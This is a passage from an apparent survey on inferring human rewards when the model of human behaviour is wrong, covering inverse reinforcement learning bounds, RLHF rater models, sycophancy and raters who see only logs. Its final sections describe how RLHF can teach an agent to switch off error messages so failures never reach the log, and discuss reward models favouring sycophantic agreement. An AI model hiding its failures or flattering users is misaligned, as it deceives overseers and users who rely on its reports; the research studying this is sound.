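They also bound the weighted divergence for particular biases. One of these is short-sightedness. A discount rate, γ, of 0.95 means that a reward counts for 95% as much if it comes one step later. If the person's rate is γ* and the model assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rates, but it can start out enormous. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500. For comparison, a model that gives a 1% chance to something the person always does has a divergence of only 4.6. A similar bound covers false beliefs about how actions affect the environment, with the same problem when γ is close to 1. So the theorem rules out very little at realistic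 sizes of bias, and the practical case for optimism rests on the experiments.

### Three gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

The first experiments used three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 3, a waypoint nearer the start gave 1 and lava gave 0. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's reward, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who knew the environment and had a discount rate of 0.98. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went in an unintended direction, so they headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint.

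Making either bias stronger increased both the weighted divergence and the error in the inferred value of the goal. Small divergences went with small errors, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence. False beliefs caused more error in one gridworld than in the other two, but they also caused more divergence there, so divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did.

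Hong and colleagues next used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the demonstrator flew. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the thrusters accelerate the craft, and others had trained too briefly to fly well. The results followed the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

In the last experiment, 10 people played a version with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner received a series of models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the imitation policy, and its reward error fell as the imitation policy's share increased.

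This result is encouraging, but the experiment improves the model in an unusually safe way, because each step adds more of the policy that the learner is trying to explain. Researchers without that policy have to correct biases one at a time, and may remove one that was offsetting another. The policy also pools ten players and imitates them imperfectly, so the result applies more to an average of people than to any one of them.

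### Judging a reward function by how it ranks policies

The distance between two reward functions' parameters can be a poor guide to how differently an AI would act on them. For example, doubling every reward changes all the numbers without changing any decision, and if the rewards are very small, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses every preference. Skalse and Abate therefore compare reward functions by how they rank policies.

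Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes this an all-or-nothing comparison. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality identifies the best policies correctly as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. Ana's habit breaks this condition because it makes the worse road her usual one. For the learner to get the whole ranking of policies right, the person has to be Boltzmann-rational, although their β can have any value. A wrong β is therefore harmless as long as the real β is the same in every state, since it only rescales the inferred rewards.

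The 2024 paper replaces the all-or-nothing comparison with a number between 0 and 1, the STARC distance. To compute it, one removes from each reward function whatever doesn't affect how it ranks policies, rescales what is left to length 1, and halves the distance between the two results. The STARC distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in exactly opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions, which are at right angles after rescaling, are about 0.71 apart. If the STARC distance is small, optimising the wrong reward function is guaranteed to lose the person only a small share of the most they could lose.

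Two of Ana's cases show how differently the two measures treat the same mistake:

| Error in the model | True advantage of the motorway | Inferred advantage | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β is 2, and the assistant assumes 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Habit adds 0.2 to her log-odds | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate test a behavioural model by supposing that the learner assumes it while the person follows a different one. With unlimited data, the learner returns a reward function that would produce exactly the observed behaviour if its model were right. The model is ε-robust to this misspecification if the returned reward function is always within ε of the true one, whatever the true one is. The definition also requires that the returned function be within ε when the model is correct, and that the model not rule out any behaviour the learner observes.

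No continuous behavioural model passes this test for all small deviations in behaviour. A model is continuous if tiny changes in the rewards cause only tiny changes in the behaviour, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. If we shrink a reward function towards zero, such a model predicts almost random behaviour for both it and its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite order. If the motorway is worth 0.01 more to Ana than the river road, she takes it on 50.25% of mornings, and if it is worth 0.01 less, on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore reverse which road we infer she prefers. Sampling error can do the same, since the standard error over 100 mornings is 5 percentage points.

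This is less alarming than it sounds, because Ana barely cares which road she takes. The STARC distance is still 1 because it measures her loss as a share of the small amount she has at stake. Skalse and Abate show that fixing the overall size of the reward function would not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large rewards that cancel out and only a tiny part that affects behaviour. Setting a minimum size for the part that affects behaviour helps much more. If one road is worth at least 1 more to Ana than the other, she takes the motorway on at most 27% or at least 73% of mornings, and an error of a few percentage points can't make the assistant mistake which road she prefers.

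### Hidden loans and hidden bets

Rewards that cancel out also explain the most surprising of these results, which concerns the discount rate. Suppose Ana can go straight home or stop at a café on the way, and going straight home is worth 5 more to her. We then add a loan to her reward function, so that she receives 950 when she enters the café and pays back 1,000 when she leaves, one step later. At a discount rate of 0.95, the loan is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so it doesn't change what she does.

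The general form of this trick is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

$$0.95\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. In the café example, Φ is 1,000 for the café and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole journey, the additions cancel except for a fixed amount that depends only on where the journey starts. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount from a given start, and no behaviour at this discount rate can show whether the additions are there.

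Suppose the learner assumes a rate of 0.95, but Ana's real rate is 0.94. The learner cannot distinguish her true reward function from the one with the loan. At her real rate, however,

$$0.95\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[0.94\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets cancels out over the journey as before. This leaves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for each visit to the café, which is more than the 5 she gains by going straight home, so an AI that has inferred the reward function with the loan and plans with her real rate takes the detour.

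A better estimate of the rate does not remove the problem. If her real rate is 0.949, a Φ of 10,000 again leaves 10. If Φ is large enough, two reward functions that the learner can't tell apart can rank the policies in almost opposite order, and then no reward function it returns can be within 0.5 of both. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the discount rate, however small, no model that is unaffected by potential shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The only exception is an environment in which actions have no effect on what happens next. All three standard models are unaffected by potential shaping, so the result applies to them.

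This result contradicted Skalse and Abate's own expectation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) said that nearly equal discount rates would presumably lead to similar rankings. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of that paper, explains that the discount rate matters in practice because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and it is hard to establish afterwards which rate produced someone's behaviour.

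The loan does no harm if the AI plans with the same wrong rate in the same environment. At 0.95 the loan is worth nothing, so the AI goes straight home, as Ana does. More generally, if an AI infers a reward function under the Boltzmann rule with the wrong rate, then plans with that rate in the environment where it watched the person, the best policy it finds is still the right one. The error in the reward function and the error in the rate may no longer cancel if someone corrects the rate or moves the AI to a new environment. This matters because the main reason to infer a reward function is to use it elsewhere.

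Errors about the environment's dynamics work in a similar way, with bets in place of loans. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the two places an action can lead to. Adding 500 to the reward for reaching one place and subtracting 500 for reaching the other then changes nothing on average. But if the true probability of reaching the first place is 51%, the bet is worth 10 on average.

In an example based on one of Skalse and Abate's, a person walks on a grid with a slippery floor. When they try to step right, they move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for all three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second. A learner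 that watched the person only on the slippery floor cannot tell which function is theirs.

### Why both sets of theorems hold

Much of the apparent conflict between the two results arises from whether rewards are limited in size. Hong and colleagues' bound for discount errors multiplies the gap between the two discount rates by the largest possible reward. If that reward has a fixed limit, a small enough gap makes the bound small. Skalse and Abate allow loans of any size, so for every gap there is a loan large enough to cause serious trouble.

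The learners in the experiments could not have inferred a reward function that rewards the demonstrator for visiting an irrelevant square and takes that reward back one step later. In the gridworlds, the learner chose among 64 possible values for the goal, all between 1 and 4. In Lunar Lander, it chose among 32 positions for the pad. A wrong behavioural model could only shift the estimates among these candidates. Skalse and Abate give an even simpler restriction, in which only one transition in the environment carries any reward. An error in the discount rate then can't change which policies are best.

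Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. They call this assumption strong, and make it because they consider ambiguity a separate problem. Skalse and Abate object that it fails in most real problems. The objection matters here because the loans and bets cause damage by leaving several reward functions that fit equally well. They also criticise the log-concavity condition as opaque and largely unexamined, and the nine-square counterexample lends some support to that criticism.

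Finally, the theorems differ in which errors they cover. Hong and colleagues bound an average error for the person's actual reward function. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a model fails if the error is large for even one reward function, even if it does well on nearly all the others. They describe how to relax this. If the true reward function belongs to some set of likely ones with 99% probability, and the learner always picks from that set when it can, then any guarantee that holds across the set holds with at least 99% probability. Choosing the set is the difficult part. A designer can easily list the possible positions of a landing pad, but would probably miss some of the things a person might care about.

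### What follows for real people

Hong and colleagues' results support investing in better models of people when the task is narrow and the designer already knows roughly what form the reward function takes. A good fit to the data isn't enough to conclude that a reward function is accurate, because the weighted divergence compares the person with the model at the *true* reward function, which the learner doesn't know. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make "catastrophically bad" inferences without knowing it.

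Researchers can measure the divergence only in people whose goals they already know. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and using it to train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. It cites both lines of work as evidence that inference from behaviour alone is brittle, although Hong and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from their results. Like Shah and colleagues' method with known rewards, the proposed method relies on people choosing in the same way on other tasks.

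Skalse and Abate's results imply that a nearly correct behavioural model doesn't by itself guarantee accurate inference. The results don't show how often inference goes badly wrong, because they don't establish how common the troublesome reward functions are. They do apply to ordinary imperfections in the model. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and someone who discounts hyperbolically has no constant discount rate for a learner to find. Skalse and Abate leave open whether models with hyperbolic discounting are equally fragile. They recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examining the reward functions it produces and combining it with other sources of data.

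Recent work has narrowed the gap between the two lines of research, mostly by restricting the reward functions considered. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that infers rewards from comparisons while using an imperfect model of the environment to estimate what it can't observe. The resulting bias shrinks roughly with the square root of the error in those estimates, so cutting the error to a hundredth cuts the bias to about a tenth. The bias still approaches zero as the error does, but more slowly than under Hong and colleagues' linear bound.

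Whether more data helps depends on which part of the behavioural model is wrong. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) tests this with a simulated demonstrator who is still learning the values of four options over 2,000 rounds. When the observer was wrong about the demonstrator's initial uncertainty, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank with more observations. An error remained despite more data when the observer assumed the wrong form of randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

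*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures error by how well a policy trained on the inferred reward function performs under the true one, in the worst of a set of environments. This avoids the problem with parameter distance. It also doesn't need to assume a unique best-fitting reward function, because the learner works out which parts of the reward function can be learned from each environment and chooses where to watch the demonstrator next. Demonstrations under different dynamics can expose hidden bets, because a bet that is fair in one environment is usually unfair in another. If the demonstrator doesn't behave as the model assumes, the guarantee still holds, with an extra error proportional to how far they fall short of the behaviour the model considers best. But all of this assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of features the learner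 already knows, with a known limit on the size of the weights.

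## Learning from a rater who compares two answers

Someone who couldn't write a good summary of a court ruling may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such comparisons to train AI systems. The overseer is a rater who reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. Developers fit a reward function to many of these choices, then train the AI to earn a high reward.

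### From votes to a reward

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes three stages of training. Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then collect votes and train a second model, the reward model, to assign a number $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved after the first stage.

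The second stage assumes the Bradley-Terry model, the two-option Boltzmann rule, usually with β set to 1. If a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the reward model incurs a loss of

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

and training adjusts its numbers to make the total loss over all votes as small as possible. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have the same reward, 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. If no other votes interfere, the total for a pair of answers is smallest when their difference in reward equals the log-odds of the votes.

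In the third stage, each answer's ideal new probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.12 multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 3.3, so small errors in the reward can have large effects on behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the votes without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula and so makes the same assumptions about raters.

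The model assumes that a single number captures how good each answer is, whoever votes and whatever the alternative. Preferences must therefore be transitive, and log-odds must add up. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. The model also assumes the same β for every pair, in effect assuming that raters are equally attentive to all of them.

A group of raters can violate transitivity even if each of them is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions to show that no single reward can fit such votes. The log-odds of the three majority preferences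 are 0.69 each and sum to 2.08, whereas differences in reward around a cycle always sum to zero. A more detailed reward model doesn't solve the problem, because separating answers that a coarser model treats as the same can expose more cycles. In tests on ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

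Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops the assumption of equal attention. In this model, a rater's log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after thinking the comparison through. The attention multiplier β is never negative and can vary from pair to pair. The default η is a preference that doesn't depend on Δ, such as one for the answer on the left or for a familiar format. It enters the rater's log-odds in the same way that Ana's habit of taking the motorway entered hers.

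The equation comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, which is related to the argument for the Boltzmann rule based on the effort of thinking. The harder a pair is to evaluate, the lower β is, and the less the true difference affects the vote. Xing uses the equation as a simplified model that the theory motivates but does not fully imply.

A nearly even vote can then mean either that the answers are close in value or that one is much better in a way that takes effort to notice. Suppose two pieces of medical advice are equally fluent, but one overlooks a dangerous drug interaction. If the true difference is 4 and β is 0.05, 55% of raters choose the better advice. They would split the same way over two answers that differ by only 0.2 if β were 1. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives a difference of 0.2 in both cases. Xing considers this confusion dangerous because subtle misbehaviour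 by an AI is one of the differences that take effort to notice. The rater in this model could find the flaw with enough effort. A rater who cannot see part of what the AI did has to guess at it, which is a separate problem.

Collecting more votes is an inefficient remedy. Suppose the true difference is 1, there is no default, and we want at most a 5% chance of picking the worse answer. Xing's lower bound is 4 votes if β is 1 and 325 if β is 0.1. If β is zero, no number of votes is enough.

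We also can't separate value, attention and defaults using votes alone. For any values we assign to the answers and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces every vote share exactly. This result closely resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and reward functions. Even if we rule out defaults, any values that agree with the majority on every pair still fit the votes, given suitable levels of attention.

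### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing proves that a single reward can fit the vote shares exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers. This condition holds when attention is equal and there are no defaults, and the fitted reward is then the true value multiplied by β. It also holds when attention is equal and each answer has some fixed appeal unrelated to its value, such as a confident tone. The reward model then fits perfectly, but its scores include the appeal of the confident tone as if it were quality. The condition usually fails when attention varies from pair to pair.

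In Xing's main example, answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. B and C could be almost the same text, except for a glaring error in C, while A has a different structure and takes effort to compare with either. Raters have no defaults, and each pair receives the same number of votes.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer | Share the fitted reward predicts |
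|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair. But the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, and they would have to sum to 0 for one set of rewards to fit all three pairs exactly. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly puts B above A.

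The fit ranks B first because it has to match each answer's total share of wins. A wins 60% of its votes against each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. B gets ahead by winning easily against C, whose error everybody notices. More votes in the same proportions would not correct the ranking. A would come first if there were twice as many votes on A against B as on each of the other pairs, so the ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collects.

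### Cycles, response times and gaze

Xing looked for such cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Of the 57,477 comparisons between 64 models, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models remained after Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Xing then measured the share of the variation in log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. This share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where one score per model was correct and cycles arose only by chance. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

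A single score per model therefore does not fit these data, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for chance, out of a maximum of 1 bit. The evidence is also weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, because chance alone would then produce a result this strong about 6% of the time. Since the votes pool many people and prompts, the cycles may come from disagreement between raters, as in the example with three groups, rather than from inattention.

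Xing's other case study can measure attention more directly because it uses an earlier experiment in which the true differences between the options are known. The experimenters set the angles of pairs of tilted bars, and 25 people made 31,854 choices about which bar in a pair was closer to a target angle. The estimated β ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. For bars one step apart in quality, these values correspond to choosing correctly 61% and 94% of the time.

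A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log-odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, about the same increase as for a full step in quality. People may look longer at the bar they are already inclined to choose, so this doesn't show that gaze changes the choice.

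Xing suggests that companies record how long raters take. The experiment with bars supports this only in part, because its participants could see everything relevant at a glance, whereas a rater who misses a flaw in a long answer may vote quickly and confidently.

### Whether people compare outcomes or decisions

RLHF began with agents that act over many steps, where a rater compares two short clips of behaviour. Researchers assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the actions in each clip fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable effects, a clip's regret is

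$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that perfect play would earn from that point on.

In one of their examples, a person compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, a car already heading for a wall escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The rewards sum to 0 in the first clip and −5 in the second, so the summed-reward model predicts that people prefer the first. But the first driver started out safe and made a crash unavoidable, which gives a regret of 100. The second driver did as well as possible, so the regret is 0. Most people would presumably choose the second clip.

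Votes based on summed reward can also fail to determine the goal. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches an exit. Adding 2 points to every step leaves the difference between two clips of equal length unchanged, so the summed-reward model predicts the same votes. But the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never leaving. Knox and colleagues prove that votes based on regret would determine which policies are best, given unlimited data. They also collected votes from online workers on a grid-based delivery game. The regret model predicted these votes better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards inferred with it led to better policies.

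*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats votes based on regret as if they were based on summed reward. The distinction mostly disappears when a language model gives a single answer to a single prompt. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues state in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that the standard method of training language models on votes follows from either assumption. The distinction returns when a rater compares long sequences of actions by an AI agent.

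Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters fit the model rather than the reverse. To be able to check the results, they taught participants the rewards in the delivery game before collecting votes. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret moved their votes towards the corresponding model, although nobody told them to use the number. Calculating that number required knowing the true reward, so the experiment could only be a proof of concept.

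Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also brought their votes closer to the matching model, with ten participants in each group. But closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward function. Votes from people trained on regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than votes from untrained people, while votes from people trained on summed reward did comparatively poorly. When participants moved to a new game after training, those trained on summed reward still followed their model more closely than untrained people, but those trained on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models and settings but not others. These effects were all measured on real people, but only in small games whose rewards the participants had just learned.

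### Lowering the weight of biased votes

Another approach keeps the raters as they are and gives each vote its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a vote reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and $k$ determines how sharply it falls. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which most people judge that a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. A vote for that answer would get a β near 0 and have little effect on the reward, while a vote for the correct answer would keep a β near 1.

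The researchers constructed the votes themselves from questions designed to trigger biases, with three votes for the biased answer for every vote for the correct one. On the larger of two datasets, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1, and 67.6% after training with adjusted values of β. On the smaller dataset, which had only 21 test questions, the improvement with adjusted values over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

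In Xing's equation, a bias shared by most raters belongs in the default η. Lowering β reduces the vote's effect on the reward model but doesn't subtract this default, so the method only works if enough unbiased votes remain and the judge can identify them. With three biased votes for each correct one, the correct votes need a β more than three times as high before the fit favours the correct answer. Compared with a fixed β, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four kinds it detected with under 55% accuracy.

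Horter and colleagues also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases it tended to get backwards, then reversing its scores for those. The experiment therefore shows that a reasonably good model of human error can rescue a reward function from simulated errors, but not that a language model can find the errors in real raters' votes, where often nobody knows the correct answer.

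A rater's vote may partly reflect the rater's circumstances rather than the question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose stress affects 20% of votes and makes a validating answer 15 percentage points more likely to win. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53 to 47, which gives the validating answer a reward advantage of 0.12. In the third stage of training, an advantage this small can more than triple an answer's odds.

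This would be a systematic error, so more raters would not average it away. Raters who share an employer and working conditions may also make similar errors, which makes the shift harder to measure. For example, if 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200 and their errors had a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. But nobody has measured either effect in RLHF raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators. The most direct test would be to check whether a rater's votes change with exposure to distressing material, but only the companies have the data for it.

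### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how it can arise from raters' choices between answers. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they consider pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting the user, and average the raters' log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this average is positive.

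The reward can therefore favour correction even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is outrageous. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are about −0.09, so the reward favours correction.

If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, a positive average no longer guarantees a reward that favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the guarantee returns if the average exceeds

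$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where ε is the model's average error in predicting vote shares, and all actual and predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. With shares between 10% and 90% and an average error of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to a steady 55.5% preference for agreement. With an error of 5 points, it rises to a 64% preference. Below the threshold, the theorem leaves the direction open.

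A misspecified choice formula makes sycophancy harder to predict, but sycophancy can arise even when the formula is correct. A reward model that predicts every vote perfectly will still favour agreement if raters do. The mistake in that case is treating raters' choices as a measure of how good the answers are.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When a language model generated several answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased with the number of answers on those prompts and decreased on the others. The experiments measured AI systems, not the raters' own bias, but the paper cites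 Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that raters tend to prefer answers matching the user's views even after accounting for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing, but this correction remains theoretical.

### Whether a wrong model still ranks well enough

A developer can reply that a reward model doesn't need to describe raters correctly as long as it ranks better answers above worse ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts votes it wasn't trained on, whether its probabilities match the observed ones, and what behaviour it produces. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise separates what reward a dataset teaches from whether that reward leads to good performance.

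The Chatbot Arena result supports this reply, since a single score per model loses very little information there. Dong and colleagues also cite a theorem by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that when each pair receives one vote from one rater, RLHF respects pairwise majorities and ranks an answer first if it beats all the others.

But this guarantee is only as reliable as the votes. If each pair in Xing's three-answer example receives a single vote, A beats both other answers about 36% of the time, and B about 35%. A method that follows these votes is almost as likely to rank B first as it is to rank A first.

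Predicting new votes is an imperfect check too. The mistaken ranking in that example predicts 63% of new votes correctly and the right one predicts 69%, but a developer who sees only the 63% can't tell that a better ranking exists. If all raters share a bias, the new votes contain it as well, so a reward model that has learned the bias will score higher. In Horter and colleagues' simulation, the models trained with a fixed β had learned to reproduce the votes, which is why they almost never gave the correct answer.

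The reply is therefore most convincing when raters can easily see which answer is better and don't share a bias. Sycophancy shows that these conditions fail often enough to matter. Shapira and colleagues could detect the problem because they used questions with known answers, but people can't make that check when they rely on an AI for answers they don't already have.

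## Raters who cannot see everything the AI did

A rater comparing two short answers can read both, but when an AI agent installs software or edits a large codebase, the rater often sees only a log and has to guess the rest. Standard RLHF doesn't account for this guessing and treats a preference between two logs as a preference between the AI's actual actions.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add a model of what the rater believes to the usual model of how the rater chooses. After seeing an observation $o$, such as a log, the rater gives a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each course of events $s$ that might lie behind it. If $G(s)$ is the total reward of those events, the rater scores the observation by its expected total:

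$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The rater then chooses between two observations by the Boltzmann rule, applied to these scores.

### An error message that never reaches the log

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. Trying to install CUDA is worth 10 if it works and −5 if it fails, or −6 if the agent has switched off error messages so that the failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the rater considers it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure. Including the drivers, those outcomes are worth 1 and −5, so the rater gives this log their average, −2.

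| Agent's choice after installing the drivers | True expected return | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with error messages off | 3 | 4.5 |

With error messages off, half of the runs end in a visible success worth 11 and half in a silent log that the rater scores at −2, for an average of 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors, although normal logging is better. The rater is already suspicious of silent logs but scores a visible failure even lower, at −4. Hiding errors stops raising the average score only when the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

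A rater's suspicion can also lead RLHF to teach the wrong behavior. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log with no CUDA output means the agent hid a failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater scores that at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater scores it accurately. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation, even though it will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failed attempt.

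Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors deceptive inflation and the doomed attempt overjustification. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it looks better to the rater and the rater overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it is actually worse than the other policy and the rater underestimates it less. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

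The paper proves that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A worse policy can therefore look better than the best one only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and it applies to the result of perfect training on unlimited votes.

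### Interpreting votes through the rater's beliefs

A learner with access to the rater's beliefs can look for a reward function that explains the votes given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four settings, two with the CUDA agent and two with a similar agent that installs Python packages. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four, while the learner with access to the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three.

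It failed in the setting from the table, where it still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages are on, so the votes depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, values of 0 for a success with normal logging and 20 for a success with error messages off fit the votes as well as the true values of 10 and 10. An AI that adopted the wrong pair would hide its errors. The researchers use "ambiguity" to mean the set of all changes in value that average to zero under the rater's beliefs for every observation and therefore don't affect the votes. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

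### Beliefs about features

Nobody could write down a rater's probability for every possible course of events, and people probably don't think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters think in features, such as whether a program has a security hole. Their belief model contains a set of features, the true strength $\lambda(\xi)$ of each feature in everything the AI might do, and the strength $\epsilon(o)$ that the rater believes each feature has after an observation. It can also include restrictions on how the rater might value the features. If $R$ lists those values, then

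$$\text{true return} = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R, \qquad \text{rater's score} = \epsilon(o)\cdot R$$

where the dot means multiplying each strength by its value and adding up the results. The learner knows everything except $R$. It solves the second equation for $R$ and uses the answer in the first. For simplicity, the main theory has raters report scores instead of votes.

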